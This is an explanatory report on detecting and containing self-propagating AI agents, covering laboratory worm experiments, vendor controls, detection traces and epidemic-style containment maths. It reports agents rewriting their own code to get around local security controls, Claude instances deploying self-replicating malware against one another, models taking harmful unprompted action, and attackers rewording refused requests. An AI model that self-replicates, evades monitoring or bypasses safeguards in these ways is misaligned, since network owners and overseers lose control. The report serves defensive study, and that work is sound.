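# Detecting and containing self-propagating AI agents on computer networks

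## What a self-propagating AI agent is, and why no vendor can switch it off

A self-propagating AI agent is a computer worm that uses a language model to decide how to enter each machine and copy itself there. A worm copies itself from machine to machine without human help, unlike a virus in the strict sense, which travels inside a host file or program and does nothing until somebody opens it. Wang Liejun, a security specialist at the Chinese firm Qi An Xin, described the same distinction to 张 (2026) for *AI蠕虫带来网络安全新挑战，或能自主部署、复制并在智能设备间传播*.

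WannaCry, probably the best-known computer worm, encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. It relied on a single known flaw, and Microsoft's patch for that flaw largely ended the spread. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier worms in general could be stopped by closing the holes they used. Some had several methods of entry, but their creators fixed the list in advance, so defenders had a finite set of holes to close. The researchers, based mainly at the University of Toronto, built a worm without such a list on an isolated laboratory network. A language model plans each attack using whatever the worm has learned about the target, so when defenders close one route, the model can propose another.

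### Weights, inference and the harness

A language model takes in text and generates text that plausibly follows, which can include computer commands. Training a model produces a file of numbers, its weights, and whoever has that file has the model. The file's size is roughly the number of weights times the size of each one. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put a Google model with 1 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on a cheap home computer, and the file was 768 MB. At 4 bits each, 26 billion weights need at least 13 GB. Some of the largest commercial models may have more than 5 trillion weights, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, and they run only in data centres.

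Inference means running a trained model to produce output. It takes enough memory to hold the model's weights and a processor fast enough to work through them, usually a graphics processor (GPU). Weaker hardware also works, but more slowly. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, split a 26-billion-weight model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 200-token answer would take more than eight minutes.

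A model only emits text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software, called a harness, is built around it. The harness gives the model instructions and a record of what has happened so far, runs the commands in its reply, stores the result and prompts it again. Guan and colleagues used a model small enough to run on one GPU, a class that had been judged too weak for this kind of work in earlier evaluations. They hypothesize that such models reason well enough but know too little, so their harness supplied the missing technical facts as the model worked. If they are right, a small model's poor score without such a harness is weak evidence of how it would perform with one.

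The Toronto model was also open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights and run them without the maker's involvement. The maker therefore has no way to switch those copies off.

### One cycle of spread

Anthropic's researchers divide replication into four stages: finding another device, gaining the ability to run code on it, setting up the software a model needs, and carrying on from the new host (Arntz, 2026, *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns*). Five stages are more useful to a defender, with copying the agent and obtaining inference counted separately because they leave different traces.

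The agent first looks for machines it can reach. Second, it tries to gain access, which in the Toronto design meant getting a foothold (the ability to run some commands) and then full administrative control. It mostly gets in through ordinary weaknesses. On their project page, Guan and colleagues list publicly known but unpatched flaws, misconfigurations and reused passwords, and they stress that the worm needed no previously unknown flaw. Third, the agent copies itself and its supporting software to the machine and starts the copy as an independent process.

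The new copy needs a model to query. It can bring the weights along, download them from a public site, or send its queries to a machine that already runs the model. The cycle then repeats, with two copies searching instead of one.

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a machine that resisted one copy of the agent may be compromised by the next. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the Toronto team's description of replicas retrying difficult machines, "each sampling a fresh reasoning trajectory". Failed attempts in a machine's log therefore don't show that it is safe from later ones.

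On the other hand, an agent has to complete every stage to spread. RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests the component tasks separately. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for seven models of an earlier generation, none of which could do all the tasks. They were good at obtaining computing power but poor at copying themselves onto it and keeping access. AISI cautioned that even a model that passed every component test might not be able to carry out the whole process. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman found a similar gap in models with 30 billion weights or fewer, which can do many of the steps individually but make mistakes when they have to do them in sequence.

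### Full and light replicas

A full replica carries the weights and runs the model on its own machine. A light replica has no model, so it can occupy a device that could never run one, such as a camera. It sends its queries to an inference host, a compromised machine that runs the model for itself and for light replicas. The Toronto worm installed the model on compromised machines with a suitable GPU, and on weaker devices it left light replicas that queried those machines.

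The two forms leave different signs for defenders to detect. A full replica is conspicuous when it arrives, because it includes a file of several gigabytes or more, and when it runs, because inference loads the processor and fills memory. Its reasoning produces no network traffic. A light replica arrives as a small file and barely loads the device, but it has to keep exchanging messages with its inference host for as long as it works. A team that watches only for large downloads will therefore miss light replicas, while one that watches only for unusual recurring connections may miss a full replica until it starts probing its neighbours. Defenders can also isolate an inference host, which leaves its light replicas with nothing to query until they find another.

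The TV boxes are an in-between case. Each box had 4 GB of memory, too little to hold the model, so each ran a slice of it, and the boxes had to exchange data constantly to produce any output. Arntz notes that such large transfers and sustained communication could make real-world replication easier to detect.

Security experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* argued that moving hundreds of gigabytes of model weights around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. That seems right for the largest models, but a model that fits on one GPU is harder to notice because its file may be no bigger than a routine backup. File size also offers no protection on a network that nobody monitors.

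### What a vendor can do, and why it does not apply

When a customer uses a commercial model, the weights normally stay on the vendor's machines. The customer's software sends each request over the internet with a key, a secret string that identifies an account, and the vendor runs the model and returns the answer. Because the vendor handles every request, it can refuse harmful ones, limit how many an account may send, close the account, or revoke the key so that any program relying on it stops working. It can also read the record of an attack and warn others. For example, Anthropic said in a 2026 report that it had blocked each malicious activity it identified and had shared information with governments and industry partners (Associated Press, 2026).

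When an agent runs an open-weight model on stolen hardware, the vendor receives no requests to refuse, count or log, and has no account to close or key to revoke. The model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests is a safeguard that stays with the weights, but Guan and colleagues note that an attacker who controls the machine can bypass it. They call vendor-side controls "structurally irrelevant". The maker could stop distributing the model, and public sites could delete it, but this would hinder only agents that download the weights afresh for each copy, not those that carry the weights with them.

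Vendors have some influence earlier, while someone is building the worm. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines the use of AI to develop the break-in code for conventional worms. Its survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters had 17 to 21 respondents per round. The median respondent in both groups expected worm risk to be lower if the models stayed behind vendor safeguards than if their makers released them openly without any. Respondents also thought that safeguards would mainly hinder less skilled attackers. Vendors may therefore prevent some worms from being built, but they lose this influence once a worm is spreading with its own model.

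Some older worms had a different kind of off switch. WannaCry's was accidental and, by Halstead and Righetti's account, halted the attack after seven hours. The Toronto team deliberately built containment features into their prototype, but defenders can hardly count on criminals to do the same. There is also no central machine to seize, because each inference host can run the model for itself and for the copies around it.

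The agent can still be stopped. It needs machines that it can reach, weaknesses in them, and somewhere to run the model. It is also slower than earlier worms, since each target takes hundreds of calls to the model. A network's owner can affect all of these things without anyone else's permission.

### Prompts that replicate, and agents that act unasked

Self-replicating prompts differ from self-propagating agents in that they spread only text. A prompt is the text that a model receives as input. Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied self-replicating prompts aimed at AI email assistants. An attacker puts instructions in a message, the recipient's assistant processes them as if they came from its user, and the assistant's outgoing mail carries the same instructions to the next assistant. The attacker takes over no machine and installs no model. Where the assistants run on a vendor's service,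 that vendor can filter the text or suspend the feature, but it can do neither to a self-propagating agent with its own weights.

People also confuse two ways such an agent could get loose. A person could build and release it, or a model could copy itself on its own initiative, which safety researchers have worried about for years under the name of autonomous replication. The laboratory worms are examples of the first. Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected to Anthropic's study on this ground, noting that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. This is a fair objection to treating the study as evidence that models would try to escape on their own. It matters less to someone defending a network, because an attacker can write those instructions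 too. Arntz cites Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois, who considers people using AI to improve their attacks the bigger current threat.

There is some evidence of unprompted misbehaviour, though it falls short of the second story. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three instances of Claude had to move a shared program to a different programming language. Given competing objectives, they deployed self-replicating malware against one another. Deploying such malware is different from a model copying its own weights. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* covers cases from the open internet, including AISI tests in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took sustained, potentially harmful action against real people and organisations.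 The makers of these commercial models can still cut off access, so the greater danger would be the same conduct in an open-weight model small enough to spread between machines.

### What anyone has seen outside the laboratory

As of October 2026, when the latest explicit assessments were made, nobody had publicly confirmed a self-propagating AI agent with its own model in the wild. Zhou and Freeman, quoted by Saxton, wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The Toronto prototype has never run outside its isolated network. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the emulated devices in Anthropic's test lacked the capacity to run the model directing the spread, so the researchers hosted it on another machine.

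However, the blog post *Rogue AI* mentions a government in the Asia-Pacific that lost 2,500 personnel records to "a swarm of open-source agents". The swarm may not have propagated itself, since an attacker can start a hundred agents by hand on rented machines. A passing mention in a blog post is also weak evidence for a first sighting of a self-propagating agent.

Specialists disagree about how much weight to put on the absence. Wang told 张 that such worms have very limited practical means of spreading for now and do not yet need a serious response, though he does not consider the long-term concern alarmist. David Lie, a Toronto professor who knew of the worm research but took no direct part in it, called it a "wake-up call" in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) and wants countermeasures as soon as possible. Zhou and Freeman's forecast supports Lie's urgency.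 They estimate, roughly and assuming past progress continues, that by the end of 2026 small models will match GLM-5.2, the much larger model that was the only open-weight one to complete their whole copying cycle. An all-clear from October is therefore a poor basis for planning a year's defences.

### The defender's tasks, in order

Because no vendor can switch the agent off, whoever runs the network has to contain it. They start by estimating how much time they have, which depends on the doubling time (how long the number of infected machines takes to double) and the removal rate (the share of infected machines that defenders isolate or clean per unit of time). If removal is slower than growth, the number of infected machines keeps rising, however good the individual tools are.

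The next step is to limit which machines the agent can reach, and this has to be done before any alarm sounds. Segmentation divides a network so that each machine can reach only the machines it needs, and egress filtering restricts the connections machines can open to the outside. Guan and colleagues ran their worm on a flat network, with no such divisions, and expect that even basic segmentation would have substantially limited its spread.

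Defenders then have to find the agent. Traffic fingerprinting can recognise a kind of activity from patterns such as packet sizes and timing, without reading the content. Endpoint detection monitors processes, files and hardware use on each machine for signs of intrusion. Honeypots are decoy systems with no legitimate users, so any contact with them is suspect.

Defenders then have to isolate and remove every copy, because a single remaining one can start the spread again. They may also redirect traffic from infected machines to a server they control, called a sinkhole, to learn which machines are affected. Much of this requires coordination with outsiders. Anthropic's researchers suggest that internet providers could look for suspicious devices, collect samples, isolate confirmed infections and tell the owners. Finally, defenders have to test the defence against something that behaves like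 the real agent. The Toronto team plan to publish their test environment for this kind of work, but to share the worm itself only with researchers who pass vetting.

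## What the laboratory experiments showed and what traces the agents left

Three experiments published between May and October 2026 supply most of the direct evidence about how self-propagating AI agents behave. Guan and colleagues released their worm into an imitation of a company network. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research group Palisade Research, tested whether models could break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. Zhou and Freeman looked at cheap consumer devices. All three teams measured what the agents could do, not how easily someone could catch them, so defenders have to use the experiments' designs and the way attempts failed to infer much of what would have been visible.

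Earlier tests, such as AISI's RepliBench, covered only parts of the process. Air and colleagues report that in 2025 a Qwen model with 32 billion weights copied itself in 70% of attempts after the experimenters gave it access to the target.

### An imitation company network

The Toronto network consisted of 33 virtual machines (simulated computers) standing in for servers, workstations and small devices such as cameras and printers. Some ran Linux and others Windows, in versions going back to 2008. The researchers planted at least one weakness on every machine, and one of these weaknesses was the flaw that WannaCry used. The worm started on a single machine with no information about the network, and the team let it run for seven days without intervening. They repeated this for a total of 15 runs, using an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU with 80 GB of memory.

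In an average run, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took administrator control of 23.1 machines and started a replica on 20.4. The 23.1 machines are 70% of the 33-machine network. The paper gives the share as 73.8%, but that is the ratio of 23.1 to the 31.3 identified weaknesses. Replicas made further replicas for up to seven generations, and the worm needed about five days to reach half the network.

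In individual attempts, the worm identified the right weakness 82% of the time, but only 44% of its attempts at exploitation succeeded. In two thirds of the failures, it chose a suitable approach but got the code wrong. In another quarter, it identified the right kind of weakness but couldn't locate it on the machine. Once it controlled a machine, it started a replica 88% of the time, helped by purpose-built tools that did most of the installation.

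Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on them. Its harness could look up published vulnerability information, so the worm did not discover these flaws itself. For two of the three machines, a single document of public instructions was enough. The result therefore concerns how fast a worm can use a disclosure, which matters for patching because attackers outside the laboratory were exploiting one of the three flaws within ten hours of its publication.

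Retries made up for many of the failures. On one of these three machines, the worm failed in 14 of 27 attempts. Replicas skip machines that the worm has already infected, so the 13 successes presumably came from 13 different runs. If so, the worm infected this machine in 13 of 15 runs, even though more than half of its attempts failed.

The results may differ on other networks because the researchers installed no endpoint detection, antivirus or active firewall, and the network was flat. It also had no well-maintained machines to slow the worm, and Guan and colleagues call this density of weaknesses artificial. They say the experiment measured how well the agent reasons about realistic weaknesses, not how well it finds rare targets or survives active monitoring. The figure of 20.4 replicas therefore does not predict how far the worm would spread in a real company. The experiment also does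 not provide a false-alarm rate for any detection method, because the network had no ordinary traffic to distinguish from the worm's activity.

### Where the worm did its thinking

The replicas reached the model through a shared pool of GPUs outside the simulated networks, which affects almost everything a defender might conclude from the experiments. Each copy of the network had five machines that were supposed to have a GPU, but the team owned only 30 GPUs and wanted to run the 15 experiments in parallel, so it put all 30 into the pool. When a replica needed the model, it passed its query to the replica that had created it, which passed it on in turn, until it reached the first infected machine. That machine sent the query to the pool, and the answer came back along the same route.

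In practice, every replica in the main runs was light. No weights crossed the network in any of the 15 runs, so a defender looking for large file transfers would have found none from the model.

The pool also let each run make roughly ten queries at once, which the researchers compare to the capacity of a worm that has already acquired a few machines with GPUs. They acknowledge that the worm may have spread faster than it would for an attacker who starts with one such machine, because that machine could become a bottleneck.

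The main runs did not test whether the worm can survive losing machines. Nobody removed any machines during those runs, and all the queries went through the first machine, so isolating it would presumably have left every other replica without a model. Guan and colleagues write that the worm has no single point of failure, because replicas redirect their queries when an inference host disappears and can reinfect machines that defenders have cleaned. They designed it to work this way, and it is reasonable to plan for that.

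### What the worm left behind

Guan and colleagues list three consistent traces. Compromised machines called back to the worm on ports (the numbered channels of a network connection) that ordinary services don't use, and a network sensor could have detected these callbacks. The worm added its own keys for SSH, the standard tool for logging in to a machine remotely, so that it could return without a password. A tool that watches for changed files could have reported the new keys. The worm also tried credentials found on one machine against many others, so central login records would have shown the same account on machine after machine.

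The researchers warn against relying on these traces. They call them "artefacts of our proof-of-concept scope", because they deliberately built a worm that did not encrypt its communications, clean up after itself or disguise its use of the hardware. Someone building a worm for criminal use would have every reason to do all three. Detection rules for the three traces take little effort and are worth having, since they also catch a good deal of ordinary intrusion, but a network that triggers none of them may still be infected.

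The worm's mistakes may be a more durable source of evidence. It often made up web addresses that did not exist on the target and requested them, which a web server records as a run of errors. It also sent malformed commands. Some services stopped responding, probably because an earlier replica's attempt had damaged them. More than half of its exploitation attempts failed, so a week of spreading must have produced many such events. These errors come from the model's limits, so an attacker could not remove them just by adding concealment. They will become rarer as small models get better at writing code, which Guan and colleagues expect.

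The replicas also exchanged messages constantly. They sent queries to the model, reserved targets so that no two attacked the same one, and shared the passwords they found. On a company network where workstations rarely communicate with one another, these messages create a new pattern of traffic, which is visible even if their contents are unreadable.

In the experiment, the agent sometimes rewrote its own code after a failure, in some cases to get around local security controls. The researchers therefore did not accept the worm's logs as proof of where it had spread. They compared a central event log with independent checks of each machine, made from both outside and inside, for a running agent process and administrator access. An intruder with administrator rights can also alter the logs on a machine it controls, so a defender needs copies that were already sent to another system. If replicas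 can change their own code, searching for files identical to a captured sample will probably miss some of them.

### Copying the model as well

The main runs used the pool in place of local GPUs, so Guan and colleagues tested full replicas separately, with GPUs physically attached to the five machines. They gave the agent administrator credentials at the start, so this test covers installation but not breaking in. The agent had to copy itself over, start a model server on the machine and launch a replica that used that server. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). On the same machines, it launched a replica without its own model in 30 of 32 attempts (93.8%).

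The researchers attribute most of the difference to routine problems with installing a model: missing software, configuration, and getting other replicas to connect. They think better-packaged software would close much of the gap. For now, the difficulty helps defenders, because an agent struggling to install a model server on a GPU machine keeps trying, and each attempt is another chance to detect it. An agent that gives up can still leave a light replica behind, so a failed installation does not mean the machine is clean.

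Air and colleagues tested breaking in and copying the model together. They ran two containers (isolated software environments) on one GPU server, with the agent in one and a vulnerable web application in the other. The application had one flaw, which was fairly easy to exploit, and no defensive layers. In a single prompt, they instructed the agent to get in, find login details and install the model, its server software and the harness on the target. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered queries. The table gives the results for the first target, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

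| Model | Type | Working copies | Rate | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open-weight | 9 of 47 | 19% | 77 of 124 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open-weight | 0 of 25 | 0% | 1 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open-weight | 4 of 31 | 13% | 0 of 31 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 16 of 48 | 33% | 11 of 59 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Commercial | 2 of 36 | 6% | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Commercial | 6 of 37 | 16% | 6 of 43 |
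| Claude Opus 4.6 | Commercial | 29 of 36 | 81% | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | Commercial | 0 of 47 | 0% | 3 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | Commercial | 0 of 85 | 0% | 42 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | Commercial | 12 of 36 | 33% | 46 of 82 |

The commercial models installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, not their own. Their rates are therefore a guide to what open-weight models might do once they catch up, and Air and colleagues use them that way.

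Excluding refusals greatly raises the rate for Qwen3.5-122B, which would be 7% if they counted as failures. Excluding them is still the right choice for judging the danger, because an attacker who meets a refusal can reword the request and try again. The samples are small, and the 95% intervals for Qwen3.5-122B (roughly 10% to 33%) and Qwen3.6-27B (roughly 22% to 48%) overlap, so the smaller model's apparent lead may be chance. The increase for Claude Opus, from 6% to 81% between the releases of May 2025 and February 2026, is harder to attribute to chance. The newest commercial model in the table is from March 2026, so a defender at the end of the year should expect higher rates than these.

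Most models were much better at breaking in than at copying themselves. Qwen3.5-122B gained administrator access in 64% of the counted runs, but its copying component found the model files in only 26%. Qwen3.6-35B gained administrator access in 81% and produced a working copy in 13%. Attacks in this experiment therefore usually left a compromised server with an unfinished installation or none at all. On a real server, this could be the result of a replica's failed attempt to copy itself, in which case the machine it came from is still infected. An administrator might assume it was only a failed or abandoned intrusion.

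### The chain of four machines

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four cloud machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with a single prompt. The agent broke into the second machine, copied its own weights and harness there and launched a new instance of itself. Each new instance then did the same to the next machine. Each target had a different flaw. The prompt contained no attack code, and nobody intervened. After 2 hours and 41 minutes the fourth machine was running a working replica, and the researchers stopped the experiment.

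This is strong evidence that the whole cycle can repeat across the internet without help, but one successful chain is little evidence of how often it would. The experimenters had also made spreading easier. Each machine already had the next target's address on file, so the agent never had to search for one, and every machine had an 80 GB GPU, so the agent could run the model wherever it arrived.

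In the container tests, the team restarted from a saved copy after each success. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate was 19% on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. Each stage used a different flaw, so the decline may reflect harder targets rather than less capable copies.

The chain would have been easy to notice for anyone watching those machines. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 27 billion weights is a 54 GB file. The average hop took about 54 minutes, including the break-in and the installation, so if the weights travelled at that precision, each machine must have received data at an average of more than 1 GB a minute during the transfer. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, the file would have been about a quarter of the size, which is easier to overlook on a busy server but still unusual on many others.

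In most of the successful runs, the agent copied the weights directly from the machine it was on. In a smaller number, it worked out for itself that the same model was available on Hugging Face, a public site that hosts open-weight models, and downloaded the weights from there. Claude Opus 4.6 did this most often. Defenders need to cover both routes, because a sensor that watches only traffic between internal machines would miss the download, and blocking Hugging Face would not stop a direct copy.

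Air and colleagues published their test set-up and the recorded traces of their runs, so anyone developing detection rules can study step by step what their agents did, though only against targets with no defences. The Toronto team withheld many details of their worm.

### Cheap devices and an open port

The Anthropic study consists of several separate tests, and combining them can make them seem to show more than they do. The test with 15 TV boxes showed only that weak hardware can run a fairly capable model. The researchers divided up the model and installed it themselves, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an account of the study by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Each box ran two of the model's layers. No software broke into a machine or copied itself in this test.

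量子位 also relays an extrapolation from this test to Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that held more than 2 million at its peak, most of them cheap Android boxes and routers. In groups of 15, they could run about 133,000 copies of the model and produce 80,000 tokens a second, about as much as 40 high-end data-centre GPUs. At the measured 0.39 tokens a second per group, the total would be nearer 52,000, so the estimate seems to be based on somewhat faster groups. Both figures are modest for so many devices, and the network would be hard to defend against because the devices are scattered across a huge number of homes.

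In a second test, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, had to get a different model of similar size running on nine types of unfamiliar device, from a small single-board computer to a PC with a powerful graphics card. It succeeded on eight, reading the error messages and installing what was missing as it went. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Defenders may therefore underestimate an agent if they judge it by its early failure rate. The notes could also help investigators, since a recovered copy might contain a record of hardware the agent had already dealt with.

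Only the test on emulated devices involved spreading. Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud machines emulating Android devices on a firewalled network and planted a worm on one of them. GLM-5.2 directed the worm, which had to install an 8-billion-parameter model on each device. The worm reached all eight devices in four of five trials and, according to 量子位, seven in the other.

Every device had an open debug port, a connection meant for developers, that required no login. For that reason, Zhou and Freeman describe their results as an upper bound on real-world success, as Saxton notes. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also described the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed.

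A different model, running on a separate server, directed how the model spread, so blocking the devices' connection to that server would presumably have ended each trial. A defender could also have watched for devices connecting to one another's debug ports, which few devices in ordinary use have reason to do. Each installation also put a model of about 4 GB or more on a device that normally stores little besides apps and settings.

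### Whether the results carry over to real networks

Critics of the Anthropic study mainly argued that the researchers had made it too easy for the agents to spread. Gregory Kurtzer, a software executive, objected that the agents had been told to do so. He wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed", Nolan reports. The Dispute Index records similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

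The open port seriously limits what the experiment shows about whether a small model could break into a well-configured device. It matters less for the devices that worried Anthropic. Kimwolf reached 2 million of them without a language model, so many evidently had some way in. The Toronto and Palisade experiments are more relevant to a company whose machines all require a login, because the agents in those experiments had to break in.

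The sceptics' argument about model size applies to all three studies. Watkins, one of the experts Live Science asked about the Palisade result, said that copying a full language model "is not like copying a small worm across a network". He said a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too many resources. He was more worried about attackers using AI agents to speed up existing kinds of crime.

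He is probably right about Mythos, but Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one GPU, did at least as well in the Palisade test as a model more than four times larger. The blog post *Personality Self-Replicators* says copying weights is hard for current models, partly because the files are so large, and treats it as a separate threat from the replication of an agent's "personality".

Light replicas carry no model weights, and the Toronto worm spread through such replicas in all of its main runs.

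Light replicas still need a host to run the model, and the Toronto model needs a large GPU. Guan and colleagues estimate that NVIDIA shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of them large enough, but few ordinary offices own one. On a network without such a GPU, the replicas have to send every query outside. The Toronto scenario begins this way, with the model running on machines that the worm has already taken over outside the company. The replicas have to keep sending queries out until the worm finds a suitable GPU inside.

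Neither side has tested its claim about monitoring. The experiments included no defenders, so they cannot show that an agent would survive on a monitored network. The sceptics have not shown that the monitoring most companies actually have would catch a light replica or a compressed model of 13 GB. I expect the agents would succeed less often on a segmented network with endpoint detection than they did in the laboratory, and at rates much closer to the laboratory's on a network where machines go unpatched and nobody reads the logs.

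## Working out how much time there is to respond

Defenders contain a worm if they remove infected machines faster than it infects new ones. The standard equation for epidemics describes that race:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − gI

- I is the number of infected machines at time t, and dI/dt is the rate at which that number changes.
- N is the number of machines the worm is able to infect, including those it already has.
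- b, the infection rate, is the number of machines that one infected machine infects per day while nearly all the others are still uninfected.
- g, the removal rate, is the share of infected machines that defenders isolate or clean per day. It equals one divided by the average time a machine stays infected, so an average of four days gives g = 0.25 a day.

The factor (1 − I/N) is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has not yet infected. It starts close to 1 and falls as the worm runs out of targets. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) uses the same equation without the removal term to model internet worms, and dates its use on malicious programs to 1991.

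### Doubling time and the condition for containment

Early in an outbreak I/N is close to zero, and the equation shrinks to dI/dt = (b − g)I. Its solution is exponential growth, I(t) = I₀e^((b − g)t), where I₀ is the number of infected machines at the start and e is about 2.718. The number has doubled when e^((b − g)t) reaches 2, so the doubling time is

T = ln 2 / (b − g), or about 0.69 / (b − g).

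If g is larger than b, the exponent is negative and the number of infected machines falls. Containment therefore requires g > b.

Suppose the number of infected machines doubles every two days and nobody is removing any yet. Then b is 0.69 / 2, or about 0.35 a day. Defenders need a removal rate above 0.35 a day, which means removing each machine within 1 / 0.35 = 2.9 days on average. This time is measured from infection, so it includes any delay before an alarm sounds.

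That target is too long if defenders were already removing machines when they measured the doubling time, because they measured b − g, and the true b is higher. With 10% of infected machines removed per day and the same two-day doubling, b is about 0.45 a day and the target drops to 2.2 days. A single overlooked machine can also push the average removal time above the target. A team that cleans nine machines in a day each and finds the tenth after a month averages 3.9 days, which misses the target.

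Barely meeting the target is not much use either, because the number of infected machines then falls slowly. If b is 0.35 a day and 100 machines are infected, getting down to one takes about 30 days when the average removal time is two days, and about seven days when it is one day.

In the equation, the worm can also reinfect machines that defenders have cleaned. If g stays below b, the number of infected machines eventually levels off at N(1 − g/b). In the example, if a team takes four days per machine, the number levels off at about 28% of the network. The worm is then still infecting machines as fast as the team cleans them, so a flat line on a chart can be mistaken for success.

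During an outbreak, defenders can estimate the doubling time from two counts of infected machines. If 6 machines were infected on Monday and 15 on Thursday, the doubling time is 3 × ln 2 / ln(15/6), or about 2.3 days. The counts should use infection dates, as far as defenders can establish them from logs, because counts by date of discovery rise whenever the search improves, even if the worm has stopped spreading.

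### Code Red and Slammer

Code Red spread on 19 July 2001 through a documented flaw in Microsoft's web server software. It infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours, at a peak rate of 2,000 a minute. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives its doubling time as a "leisurely" 37 minutes. That makes b about 1.1 an hour, so defenders would have had to remove infected machines within 53 minutes on average to stop the worm's growth. Removing the flaw from most of the affected machines took sixteen days.

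The equation fits this outbreak well. It predicts that a worm starting from one machine and doubling every 37 minutes would infect half of 360,000 machines in 11.4 hours and 90% in 13.3 hours, close to the recorded 14 hours.

Slammer began spreading on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which a patch had existed since the previous year. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. They treat this as a minimum because a programming error in the worm kept some infected machines from ever contacting the networks they were monitoring.

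To contain Slammer by removal, defenders would have needed to act within about 12 seconds of each infection. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour. Conditions for blocking were nearly ideal because little else on the internet needed the port the worm used. The filters relieved the congestion, but almost every vulnerable machine was already infected.

Code Red spread more slowly than Slammer because it had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply, so network delays limited it. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet and needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. Within about three minutes, the copies were competing for bandwidth and growth slowed. At the early growth rate, the equation predicts that Slammer would have reached 90% of its targets in less than three minutes. The equation overstates growth once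 infected machines start to share a scarce resource, which for an AI agent is likely to be inference.

### How fast and how widely containment has to act

*Internet Quarantine* tested what it would take to stop a worm like Code Red. Moore and colleagues simulated 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered among the internet's roughly 4.3 billion addresses. Each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second. The researchers counted a defence as fully effective if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours in 95% of simulated outbreaks.

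"Internet Quarantine: Requirements for Containing Self-Propagating Code" compared two defences against a worm. Address blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, so defenders have to identify each one. Content filtering blocks any traffic that contains a known piece of the worm, so defenders only have to identify the worm once. Blacklisting worked if every participant blocked a machine within 20 minutes of its infection. Content filtering worked if it began within two hours of the start of the outbreak.

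The 20-minute limit is the containment condition in another form. At ten attempts a second, an infected machine needs about 20 minutes on average to hit a vulnerable one, so 1/b is 20 minutes. Blocking it sooner means that it infects fewer than one other machine on average. (The simulated worm doubled about every 14 minutes, faster than the real Code Red, for which the same calculation gives the 53 minutes above.)

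A worm ten times faster leaves much less time to respond. Blacklisting had to take effect within 3 minutes, and content filtering within 18 minutes, to keep infections to 10% of vulnerable machines.

The blacklisting figures are the better guide for AI agents. Content filtering depends on the worm sending recognisable content every time. Moore and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, it would work no better than blacklisting against a worm that keeps changing its form. An agent that composes a new attack for each target is close to that case. Parts of its software may stay the same from copy to copy, but a time estimate shouldn't rely on this until a captured sample has been examined.

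All these figures assume that everyone takes part. In more realistic simulations with a two-hour reaction time, the worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines when content filtering at the edge of customer networks covered 75% of the internet's component networks. Filtering by the 40 best-connected internet providers kept infections below 5% of vulnerable machines, because most traffic passes through those providers. But when the worm made 100 attempts a second, even the top 100 providers could not keep infections below 18%, however fast they reacted, because a few routes bypassed them. Similarly, inside an organisation, a fast response elsewhere will not make up for a branch office or forgotten laboratory network where nobody can isolate machines remotely.

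A few lucky infections at the start put a worm well ahead of the average curve. After four hours without any defence, the simulated worm had infected 55% of its targets on average, but at least 80% in the worst 5% of outbreaks. Moore and colleagues therefore advise against designing a defence for the average outbreak. For the same reason, a doubling time estimated from the first few infections should have a wide margin of error.

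### Placing the AI agents on the same scale

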